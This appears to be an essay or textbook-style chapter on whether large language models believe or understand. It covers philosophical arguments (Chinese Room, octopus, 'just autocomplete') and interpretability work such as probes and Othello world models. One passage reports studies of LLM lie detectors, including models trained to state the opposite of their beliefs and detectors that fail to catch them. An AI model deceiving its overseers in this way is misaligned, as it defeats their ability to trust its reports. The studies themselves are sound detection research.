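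The experiment used three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each setting had 500 cases, and the model gave 16 outputs per case, of which three were probability judgements and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For instance, the model might be told to say yes if the probability of disease is above one third, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if she is not. In all three versions, anyone who simply weighs the expected gains and losses should say yes when the probability is above one third.

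For each kind of decision *j*, the model of behaviour that they fitted was

log odds of a yes = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × log odds of *z*, with *β*ⱼ greater than zero.

A higher degree of belief must always make a yes more likely, because without this restriction a single number could in principle encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. Smolin and Wilder then estimated *z* for new cases from the probability judgements alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the probability judgements.

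For highly capable LLMs, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for less capable LLMs. In the best models, one stated probability did over 90 per cent as well as an estimate drawn from all the other outputs. Predictions for these models also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted their method to two settings and applied it to the third. Wording clearly affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, but this difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

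For an interpretationist, this comes close to showing that the most capable models have beliefs about these matters. Someone who treats behaviour as evidence will ask what else could produce the same pattern. A hospital's risk calculator, which compares one score with various cut-offs, would do perfectly on the kidney cases, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. But it could not read the transcript of a game and decide whom to vote out. The models made consistent decisions in three unrelated subjects, all from instructions in ordinary prose, which rules out many simple imitators. However, each decision was a single choice about a yes-or-no question, so the main results don't show whether the models would use the same number to guide a long series of actions, as we would expect if it reflected a belief.

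Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two conversations with the same model could therefore involve noticeably different degrees of belief about the same patient, which raises the question of whether the model or the individual conversation would have the belief. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They also warn that whatever makes the models so predictable may work quite differently from human belief.

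## What must a critic show who says that something necessary is missing?

A sceptic can accept that a chatbot behaves just as a believer would and still deny that it believes anything. The usual reason is that it lacks something belief requires. With N standing for the missing ingredient, the argument about understanding runs:

1. Understanding requires N.
2. The system lacks N.
3. Therefore the system does not understand.

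The critic argues that understanding requires N and that the system lacks N. If both premises are true, the system does not understand, but each premise needs its own support. The first covers everything that could understand, so a single creature that understands without N refutes it. The second is about one system, and a critic may have to check it again when the developers release a new version. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of exchange the Game of Lacks. Someone who says the system understands can reply that N is not needed, or that N is needed but the system has it.

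One of their examples is Butlin and Viebahn's argument that LLMs cannot assert anything. On this view, a speaker who asserts something must be open to sanctions for breaking the rules of assertion. A sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and nothing is bad for an LLM because it has no interests. A critic who makes this argument has to defend each of the three conditions that LLMs supposedly fail to meet.

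Cappelen and Dever look for exceptions to proposed necessary conditions for thought among human beings, who differ greatly in their senses, their bodies and their interest in other people. If someone who can think fails a condition, it isn't necessary for thought. They also warn that a feature that seems to be missing may be present in an unfamiliar form. If a critic says that understanding requires perception, for example, someone who thinks an LLM understands might argue that it perceives the world through the text it receives.

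### Running the argument backwards

An attributor can also argue in the other direction, from evidence that the system believes or understands to the conclusion that it has what the critic says is missing. Suppose there is good evidence that Smith murdered Jones. Someone objects that the murderer shot Jones and so must own a gun, and that Smith has no gun. We could conclude either that Smith is innocent or that he has a gun nobody knew about. Cappelen and Dever think the choice depends on which claim has the better evidence. If Smith has signed a confession, and the only reason to think he is unarmed is that most people in the area are, then he probably owns a gun. If the only evidence against him is that he owed Jones money, and a careful search of his house and the gun shops' records finds nothing, he may well be innocent.

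In the same way, an attributor who is confident that the chatbot understood the coin story can accept that understanding requires N and conclude that the chatbot has N. For example, suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a system understands and, on unrelated evidence, a 30 per cent chance that it has N. The chance that it understands without N is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, or 56 per cent. If she learns that understanding requires N, she must rule this combination out. When she rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, the chance that the system understands falls to about 55 per cent and the chance that it has N rises to about 68 per cent. But if she had started with good evidence that N was absent, and so put its chance at 2 per cent, the chance that the system understands would fall to about 7 per cent.

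This calculation assumes that the attributor's evidence for understanding does not depend on N, but often it does. If the objection to convicting Smith is that the police forged his confession, pointing out that Smith confessed does not answer it. Similarly, a critic may say that good answers are evidence of understanding only in things that have N, because things without N can give the same answers by imitation. An attributor who replies that the chatbot's answers show that it understands, and so must have N, begs the question. She needs a separate reason to trust the answers, such as evidence that systems without N usually fail the test. The critic needs a reason too, since the possibility of forgery alone does not discredit a confession. Cappelen and Dever are right that the reversal is fair against someone who offers only a feeling that LLMs are not the sort of thing that understands.

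### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader can tell, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could answer questions such as whether the man ate the hamburger using stored information about restaurants, and some enthusiasts claimed that the programs literally understood the stories.

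Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and handing back other symbols. He does not know that the batches contain background information, a story and questions about it, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand. Eventually his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's, and to people outside they look as good as his English ones, but he has not understood a word of the Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program is not sufficient for understanding.

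Searle thinks the missing ingredient is meaning. A program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no semantics, which would connect the symbols to what they are about. In people, he says, the brain makes this connection through its biology. He allows that other materials might do the same, and compares this to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. So even if the room shows that no program is sufficient for understanding, a critic who denies that a particular computer understands must also claim that nothing else about the computer supplies the meaning. Searle does claim this, but the room does not establish it.

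The best-known objection is the systems reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that, on this reply, the example directs attention to the wrong agent. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that if the man memorised everything and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. If his opponents say that a second system inside the man understands, Searle asks what reason they have to think so, apart from its good answers. Whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. Searle adds that his stomach also processes information, on some descriptions, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

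Searle is right that the systems reply does not prove that the system understands, but he uses the room to argue that it does not, and he has to prove that. He argues that the man does not understand and that the system is only a part of him. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as a cold house can contain a hot stove. He also says that the system knows only that one squiggle follows another, but anyone who accepts the systems reply will deny this. Neither side has shown what goes on in the system, so the room does not settle whether the system understands.

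Cappelen and Dever advise ignoring the Chinese Room. They think the judgement of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users counts for far more than anyone's reaction to a strange story. They add that ChatGPT can do things the man in the room apparently cannot, such as writing poems and computer code. These replies miss Searle's point. In his story, everyone outside the room also believes that someone inside understands Chinese, and adding more people outside would not help them find out. He also allows the man any program at all, including one that writes poems. But Cappelen and Dever have good reason to distrust intuitions about the room, because nobody has ever seen a person answer questions this well by following written rules, and a rulebook that made it possible would be nothing like a phrasebook.

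The two sides reason in much the same way. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. Cappelen and Dever treat it as a fact that ChatGPT understands questions, and reject any theory that denies it. But almost everyone agrees with Searle about thermostats, while people disagree about ChatGPT.

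Searle accepts that we can sometimes attribute a mind by default, but he claims to have rebutted that default. If a robot behaved like a person in a wide range of situations, he says, we would rightly suppose that it had a mind "until proven otherwise". We would give up the idea only when we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. Everybody already knows that an LLM is a program running on a computer, so the dispute is about whether that knowledge is a good enough reason to withdraw the attribution.

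### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the words themselves and meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate.

They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It has never seen the things they write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The octopus then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It manages small talk, but when A is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, it cannot give useful advice.

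In the bear example, Bender and Koller predict how a system will perform, and sensible advice from a system in emergencies that nobody had written about would be evidence against that prediction. But they also hold that the octopus means nothing by its replies even when they are good, because A supplies the meaning, and good advice would not refute that claim.

Cappelen and Dever reply that a speaker can use a word to refer to something without being able to identify it. Many philosophers of language are externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history and on other speakers. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who is completely wrong about who Gödel was can still use his name to refer to him. People today can talk about Plato because a chain of speakers and writers connects them to him. People who had contact with the world wrote most of ChatGPT's training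 text, so such a chain could extend to ChatGPT too.

This reply rebuts the demand that a speaker be able to recognise a coconut. It also shows how an LLM differs from an ant that happens to trace the word "Paris" in the sand, since the ant's marks have no connection with the city. But when a photocopier reproduces a page about Paris, the copy is also about Paris, because its words are connected to the city through whoever wrote the page, and the photocopier understands nothing. So a chain of this kind may explain what the words refer to without showing that the system producing them understands them. A critic can add that people who borrow the name "Gödel" already understand many other words, some of them learned by handling and seeing things, whereas the octopus has to borrow all its words.

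Bender and Koller also think that people learn language by noticing what others are attending to and guessing what they intend to say. Cappelen and Dever answer that most people may learn this way, but that this doesn't rule out other ways of learning. Animals that communicate may be unable to guess what others intend, though a critic could question whether they understand language in the relevant sense.

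The claim that LLMs learn only from form is also less secure than it was in 2020. Developers now train many systems on images as well as text and adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. A critic would have to explain why neither the images nor the ratings give the system what the octopus lacks.

### A body, or contact with the world

Some critics say that a mind needs a body, while others require only contact with some kind of world. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, in an interview quoted by Cappelen and Dever, says that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be a simulation. Cappelen and Dever observe that many people believe in gods who think without bodies, and that nobody treats research on the body's role in human thought as proof of atheism. Such research can show how human minds work, but a critic who says that every mind must work this way needs a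 further argument.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives a more exact condition, that something can have a belief about the world we share only if it can update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. If the user says that she has just found the coin stuck to the bottom of the cup, a chatbot that believed the coin was on the bed should revise that belief.

Cappelen and Dever first reply that many people are too dogmatic to update their beliefs properly and still have beliefs. This is weak, because Shanahan asks for the ability to update beliefs, and someone who will never change her mind about politics still notices that it has started to rain. Their other reply is better. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. Its stated confidence that the marble was red was 99.9 per cent, and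 fell to zero when they added that the marble was small.

A critic might object that ChatGPT had only received more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is one way of learning about the world, and that our own contact with the world is also mediated, by our senses. The critic may then say that we can check one sense against another, or go and look, while an LLM that receives only text has to trust what people tell it. Cappelen and Dever reply that it can check one person's testimony against another's. Jurors do much the same when they compare witnesses to a crime they did not see. But jurors have seen streets, cars and knives before, and a critic will again ask how anything could understand testimony if it had never come across the things it describes.

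Giving a system cameras and arms would satisfy some of these critics, but not Searle. He imagines that some of the symbols reaching the man in the room come from a television camera, and that some of the symbols he hands back move a robot's legs. The man knows none of this and still understands only the rules. Searle concludes that sight and movement would add nothing to the program's understanding. A critic who thinks a body is what's missing therefore has to answer Searle as well as the attributors.

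### "It's just predicting the next word"

Many dismissals of LLMs don't name a missing ingredient. Cappelen and Dever collect examples, including Gary Marcus's description of LLMs as "little more than autocomplete on steroids". These critics seem to reason that because LLMs predict text, they are just text predictors. That doesn't follow. Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is also worth a hundred dollars.

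A stronger version adds that text prediction fully explains everything an LLM does. Cappelen and Dever object that nobody knows how to establish this claim or the corresponding one about the human brain. They also object that it begs the question. If "everything an LLM does" includes understanding questions, the critic has granted that LLMs understand, and if it leaves understanding out, she has assumed that they don't.

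Their second objection is too quick. The critic can describe what needs explaining in neutral terms, for example that the chatbot produces the words "on the bed" when someone asks about the coin. She can then argue that text prediction explains this and that we need not suppose any understanding. This argument does not assume that understanding is absent. But she still has to provide the explanation, and naming the network's training task does not explain how the network performs it.

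Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, examine two kinds of such dismissal, which have been nicknamed "Justaism". One is that an LLM is just a next-token predictor. They reply that, by the same reasoning, humans are "just next-child producers", because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. A simple goal can produce a complicated system. They concede that our ancestors may have lived in a richer environment than the text on the internet, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting text produces thought, but it does show that a simple goal doesn't rule thought out. They also point out that most LLMs now go through further training, so it is often false that they learn only to predict the next token.

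The other dismissal is that an LLM is just a machine. A critic who defines cognition as a human capacity cannot be refuted on this point, but only because of the definition. A more moderate critic allows that machines might think but asks for very strong evidence, because people readily see thought in programs like ELIZA. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have the opposite bias, since they have often underestimated animals and tend to prefer human advisers to algorithms that do as well or better. This does not show that the two biases cancel out, and which one matters more may depend on who is judging.

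Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Searle, as well as Bender and Koller, from their criticism because those critics give substantive arguments. Someone who says that an LLM only repeats what it has memorised could also give a substantive argument, by showing how much the LLM relies on memory in a given task and why that is incompatible with thinking, given that people also rely on memory when they reason.

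### Acting without understanding

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, accepts that LLMs do impressive things. He thinks ChatGPT's summary of the *Divine Comedy* was better than a mediocre student's. He also thinks they are agents of a new kind, because training lets them learn and improve their behaviour, as a sea wave cannot. But he denies that they think, reason or understand. His argument can be put like this:

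1. Understanding a text requires working with its meaning.
2. LLMs work statistically on the formal structure of texts and not on their meaning.
3. So LLMs do not understand texts, however successfully they act.

For him, the novelty of these systems is that successful action no longer requires intelligence.

Floridi cites LLMs' mistakes as part of his evidence that they do not work with meaning. He asked ChatGPT for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, who is Laura, and it gave a foolish answer. He used a version from January 2023 and expected such errors to disappear as developers corrected them. If these errors are evidence that LLMs do not work with meaning, steady success on new questions of the same kind must be some evidence that they do. Floridi could reply that success would make no difference because a statistical process never works with meaning. But then ChatGPT's failure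 isn't evidence either, and he needs a separate argument that a statistical process cannot work with meaning.

Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, and nobody has found one that responds to meaning as such, yet people understand what they read. So a system can work with meaning even if none of its individual processes does. The most direct evidence against Floridi would be a network that builds an internal record of the situation a text describes, such as where a coin is, and uses that record to produce its answers. Researchers have looked for such records, and their results need separate discussion.

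Floridi holds that LLMs have agency without intelligence, and both parts of this view have opponents. Cappelen and Dever link mental states so that anything that acts has intentions and goals. If they are right, a critic who grants that LLMs act has already granted them much of a mind. *Transforming Agency* (2024) denies that LLMs are autonomous agents and warns against the idea of agency without intelligence. Floridi can avoid the first objection by using "agency" in a less demanding sense, but then it is less surprising that agency can exist without intelligence.

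### Explaining the evidence away

A critic does not always need to prove that understanding is absent, but can try to leave the question open by showing that the attributor's evidence is worthless. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) assess two ways of doing this in *Deflating Deflationism*. Two of the four researchers work at Google, which builds LLMs. They start from the view that if something converses coherently and knows about many subjects, we should take it to have a mind until we find a reason not to. They quote Stevan Harnad, a critic of ChatGPT, who wrote in 1992 that it would be arbitrary to deny that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind just because it turned out to be a machine.

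A critic can undermine the evidence by showing that a system's success is fragile. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she has memorised the answers. Critics have found LLMs that pass a test but fail a slightly different version. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that such failures can lower our confidence that a system has an ability, but only if lacking the ability is the best explanation for the failure. For example, some LLMs have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but an LLM usually receives the word in chunks of several letters, so its mistake is more like failing to see the letters than failing to reason about them.

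People also make strange mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. LLMs have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Some LLMs still gave that answer when the riddle was changed to say that the surgeon was a man. The Moses mistake doesn't show that people can't reason, and Grzankowski and colleagues think we should be equally careful about drawing that conclusion about LLMs from their mistakes.

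The other way to undermine the evidence is to explain how the system's behaviour came about. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when his trainer's posture changed. Once people knew this, they no longer had a reason to think he could add. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that such an explanation must compete with the mental one and be better than it. An explanation in terms of next-token prediction often doesn't compete, because a system may have to reason to predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Likewise, a person's behaviour can be explained both by neurons and by beliefs. The explanation of Clever Hans's behaviour did compete, because it implied that he would fail whenever nobody in front of him knew the answer.

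They also think mental explanations are often more informative. If an LLM passes a false-belief test because it can keep track of what people believe, it should pass other tests that need the same ability. The slogan "It predicts the next token" fits success and failure equally well. This is a good objection to the slogan, but it is in tension with their defence of LLMs that fail. The more failures someone who attributes mental states to an LLM excuses, the less her explanation predicts. To keep it more informative, she would have to say beforehand which failures would count against it.

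Some critics claim that a system's history rules out understanding. Bender and three colleagues argued in 2021 that an LLM's text cannot be based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because the LLM's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a network might learn to model people's thoughts in order to predict what they write, or to win good ratings from them. They place the burden of proof on the critic, who has to show both that the system lacks a certain history and that understanding requires it.

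They think everyday talk gives us some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to LLMs, as long as we understand these in an undemanding way, but that we should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. One undemanding account, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, treats a belief as an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They admit that this may leave out much of what human belief involves, but argue that such a state would still be mental. A critic who had a richer kind of belief in mind can accept all of this. Anyone who says that an LLM has even the simpler kind still needs evidence that it has such states.

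### Chalmers's challenge to both sides

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers says that anyone who thinks LLMs are not conscious should name a feature X, show that LLMs lack it, and give good reasons to think that whatever lacks X probably isn't conscious. He sets a matching task for those who think LLMs are conscious, who should name a feature, show that LLMs have it, and give good reasons to think that whatever has it is probably conscious. Chalmers was asking about consciousness rather than understanding, but the same demands make sense for both.

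Cappelen and Dever might argue that LLMs understand because they can answer many different questions in conversation. Hardly anyone denies that LLMs have this ability, so Cappelen and Dever would mainly need to show that whatever has it probably understands. Bender and Koller might say that what's missing is learning from something other than text. They would have to show that today's systems lack this, or have too little of it, and that whatever lacks it probably doesn't understand. Someone who says "It's just autocomplete" has to say what autocomplete lacks to meet the challenge.

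A critic who says that a system lacking some feature X, such as a body, probably doesn't understand can allow for exceptions, whereas a single exception would refute the claim that understanding requires X. But she then has to weigh her claim against the system's behaviour, because an LLM that lacks X and passes hard tests of understanding may be one of the exceptions. Most things without wings never leave the ground, but that is a poor reason to doubt that a balloon overhead is in the air. She would need to show that X matters even among systems that pass those tests, and so far there are few such systems to learn this from.

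## How could an internal condition be shown to be met?

A critic might say that a chatbot can understand the story about the coin only if it keeps some internal record of where the coin is. Such a record is easier to look for in a neural network than in a brain. A network computes a long series of numbers, called activations, between receiving a text and producing an answer. A researcher with a copy of the network can read any of these numbers, or change them and see what happens.

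*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence about what goes on in a language model into three levels. It illustrates them with a false-belief story like the one about Sean's book, in which somebody moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away.

- At the behavioural level, researchers ask where Maxi will look and score the answer. "The blue cupboard" is right, but the system may have met the story in training or may be relying on a shortcut.
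- At the representational level, they look for information in the activations. They might ask whether the activations show where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is.
- At the mechanistic level, they find out whether the system uses that information. If they change the stored belief from blue to green and the system now answers "the green cupboard", the information probably helped to produce the original answer.

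Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest kind but say it is scarce. To gather it, researchers need access to a model's internal numbers, so most of them study small models and narrow tasks.

### Information that makes no difference

Researchers usually search the activations with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from them. They run the network on many stories in which they know where the coin is, train the probe on the activations from some of these stories, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the new stories, the activations contain information about where the coin is, though the network may not use it.

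Imagine a tiny network that reads stories about coins and cups and answers either "bed" or "cup". On the way to its answer it computes just two numbers. The number *a* is 1 if the story mentions a bed and 0 if it does not, and *b* is 1 if somebody turned the cup upside down and 0 if nobody did. The network then calculates

score = 4*a* + 0*b* − 2

and answers "bed" if the score is above zero. In the original story both numbers are 1, so the score is 2 and the answer is right. A probe could tell from *b*, with perfect accuracy, whether anyone had turned the cup over. But if a researcher changes *b* from 1 to 0, the score is still 2 and the answer is still "bed". If she changes *a* to 0, the score falls to −2 and the answer becomes "cup". The network says "bed" whenever a story mentions a bed, even if the cup stayed upright the whole time.

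A probe can also mislead by doing too much of the computation itself. In this network, a probe that receives both numbers could learn that the coin is on the bed only when *a* and *b* are both 1. It would then give the coin's true position in every story, but only because the probe combines the two numbers, which the network never does.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what an internal state would have to be like to count as a belief. They look for an internal marking of sentences as true or false that an LLM uses to determine what it writes. They prefer to look inside because they thought an LLM's behaviour would reveal little about what, if anything, it believes. For example, we can measure how sure a person is of something by offering her bets for real money, but an LLM cannot collect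 winnings. Smolin and Wilder's later success in predicting models' decisions suggests that behaviour can tell us more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected, at least about the most capable models.

A state can meet each of the four proposed conditions to a greater or lesser degree. One of them, accuracy, requires that what a probe reads off the model is mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers test for accuracy by running the probe on settled facts, such as the capitals of countries.

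A probe can pass this test without detecting truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that scored well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their statements contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is close to chance. Accuracy varied with the layer of the network and the training method, but the probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

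Adding negations to the training sentences is easy, but it is harder to rule out other properties that correlate with truth, such as being easy to check online or being something most Westerners believe. Researchers can score a probe only on claims whose truth they already know, and those claims usually have these properties too.

Coherence requires that the beliefs fit together. A probe should give the same reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should work on sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test for this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 70 per cent confident that it is even should be 30 per cent confident that it is odd. However, many other sets of claims also fit together, such as those that are true in some imaginary world, so a probe that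 looks only for coherence might find those instead of the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein report that a probe designed by Burns and colleagues, which relied mainly on coherence, also broke down when they rephrased sentences with negations.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading beliefs work across subjects. To test this, a researcher could train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants. Marks and Tegmark found signs of failure within a single subject. The pattern that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but we would struggle to find them.

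The use condition requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose someone is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers reverse the model's mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should stop recommending the umbrella and perhaps suggest the newspaper. If its advice stays the same, the mark may play no part in the advice, like the number *b*. The right change is not always easy to predict, because an honest adviser and a liar both need true beliefs but use them to say different things.

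Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no internal representation. A model that fails their conditions might therefore still have beliefs under one of those theories, although they think describing it as having beliefs would be much less helpful.

Finding a suitable internal state is still difficult. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes they tried could not reliably tell false answers from true ones, especially when both came from the same character. A probe that tracks the character's opinions may have found something coherent that the model uses, without finding what the model itself takes to be true.

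In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney verified the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning and checking that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. When models were simply prompted to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. Another LLM that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had favoured beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

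### A network that learned a board game

All these probes test for a general mark of truth. But a system could represent where things are without one, as a map shows where a river is without labelling any sentence "true". Researchers have had more success finding representations of this kind.

The best-known example comes from Othello, a board game played on 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of her opponent's discs in a line between two of her own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times.

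*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a network that predicts sequences only memorises surface patterns or represents the process behind them. The researchers trained a small GPT model only to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each move was represented by one of 60 symbols, one for each square that is empty at the start. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

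The network's top choice was an illegal move 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time after. A second version, trained on about 110,000 games between human players, chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another version without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible. It still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

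They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any of the network's eight layers. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for about 47 per cent of squares.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
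|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important control. If the nonlinear probe had worked out the board entirely by itself, it should have done about as well there. But it might still have done part of the work, and the network might have ignored the information, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations. They picked one square, for example E6, and asked what the activations would have to be for the probe to read that disc as black instead of white. They found out by repeating the step

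new *x* = *x* − *α* × (∂*L*/∂*x*)

*x* stands for the activations, *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and *α* sets the size of each step. Unlike probe training, this procedure keeps the probe fixed and adjusts the activations. The researchers had to repeat the change in every later layer, because the network would otherwise restore information about the original board. After the change, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than the real one.

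Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the remaining doubt about the probe. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Nanda's team found that a linear probe could read the board if it was trained to tell "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white. A disc can be scored +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to her opponent, and the turn can be scored +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to find colour, and a linear probe calculates a weighted sum, which cannot give a product.

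Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented similar features of it.

### Predicting planets without gravity

The Othello experiment shows that a network can build a record of the situation behind a sequence by learning to predict it, but not that this always happens. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately, but he could not explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, the same force that makes objects fall on Earth.

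Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws. They used those laws to simulate many solar systems and trained the network on the planets' positions at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, which it did badly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between parts of the data.

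They also developed a more general test, which looks at how a network generalises from a few examples. In Othello, two different lists of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, train the network briefly on some lists with these labels, and see what it predicts for other lists. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores:

- how often the network gives the same label to two lists that lead to the same board
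- how often it gives different labels to two lists that lead to different boards.

A network needs to do well on both measures, because one that always answers 0 would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. In Othello, the networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than according to the board. A network may therefore keep a record of the board that affects its moves, but not use that record when it has to learn something new about the game.

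Most people who understand that a dropped coin falls could not state Newton's law either, but they expect the coin to fall whether they are watching it, drawing it or answering a question about it. The orbit network lacked this consistency, since its answers about force did not fit the orbits it predicted accurately.

Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from the training data. In an earlier study, Vafa and others trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did very badly when the researchers introduced legal detours that drivers rarely take. The street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible roads. In the same study, a network trained on random Othello games passed consistency tests that a network trained on championship games failed. Random games reach many positions that good players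 avoid, much as random driving would cover many streets that taxi drivers seldom use.

This cannot fully explain the orbit result. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that gravitational forces did not appear in the network's internal representations even after training on 20 billion tokens. It looks for the cause in inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn from limited data.

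### Evidence from language models

It is much less clear what a complete record would contain for the stories language models deal with than for Othello or simulated orbits, which have exact rules. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and others in which two fairly small language models read false-belief stories like Maxi's. Using probes, the researchers could decode what the character believed separately from what was true. When they changed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance changed, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and others found that records of what was true were fairly stable, but that records of what someone else believed varied with wording that should not have mattered. Records that vary in this way fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition.

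There is also some evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that when it writes a rhyming couplet, it activates possible rhyme words at the end of the first line, before it has written the second. When they suppressed the planned word or put in another one, the second line changed. The developers of the leading models do much of this research themselves, and van Duijn and colleagues note that outsiders may be unable to repeat it.

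Van Duijn and colleagues also list a 2026 study by Gurnee and others, who removed activations in what they call "J-space". According to the textbook, the results support the claim that these activations take part in higher-order tasks. The textbook classes this as evidence about consciousness, which is a different question from whether a model believes or understands anything.

### Could such experiments find a mind?

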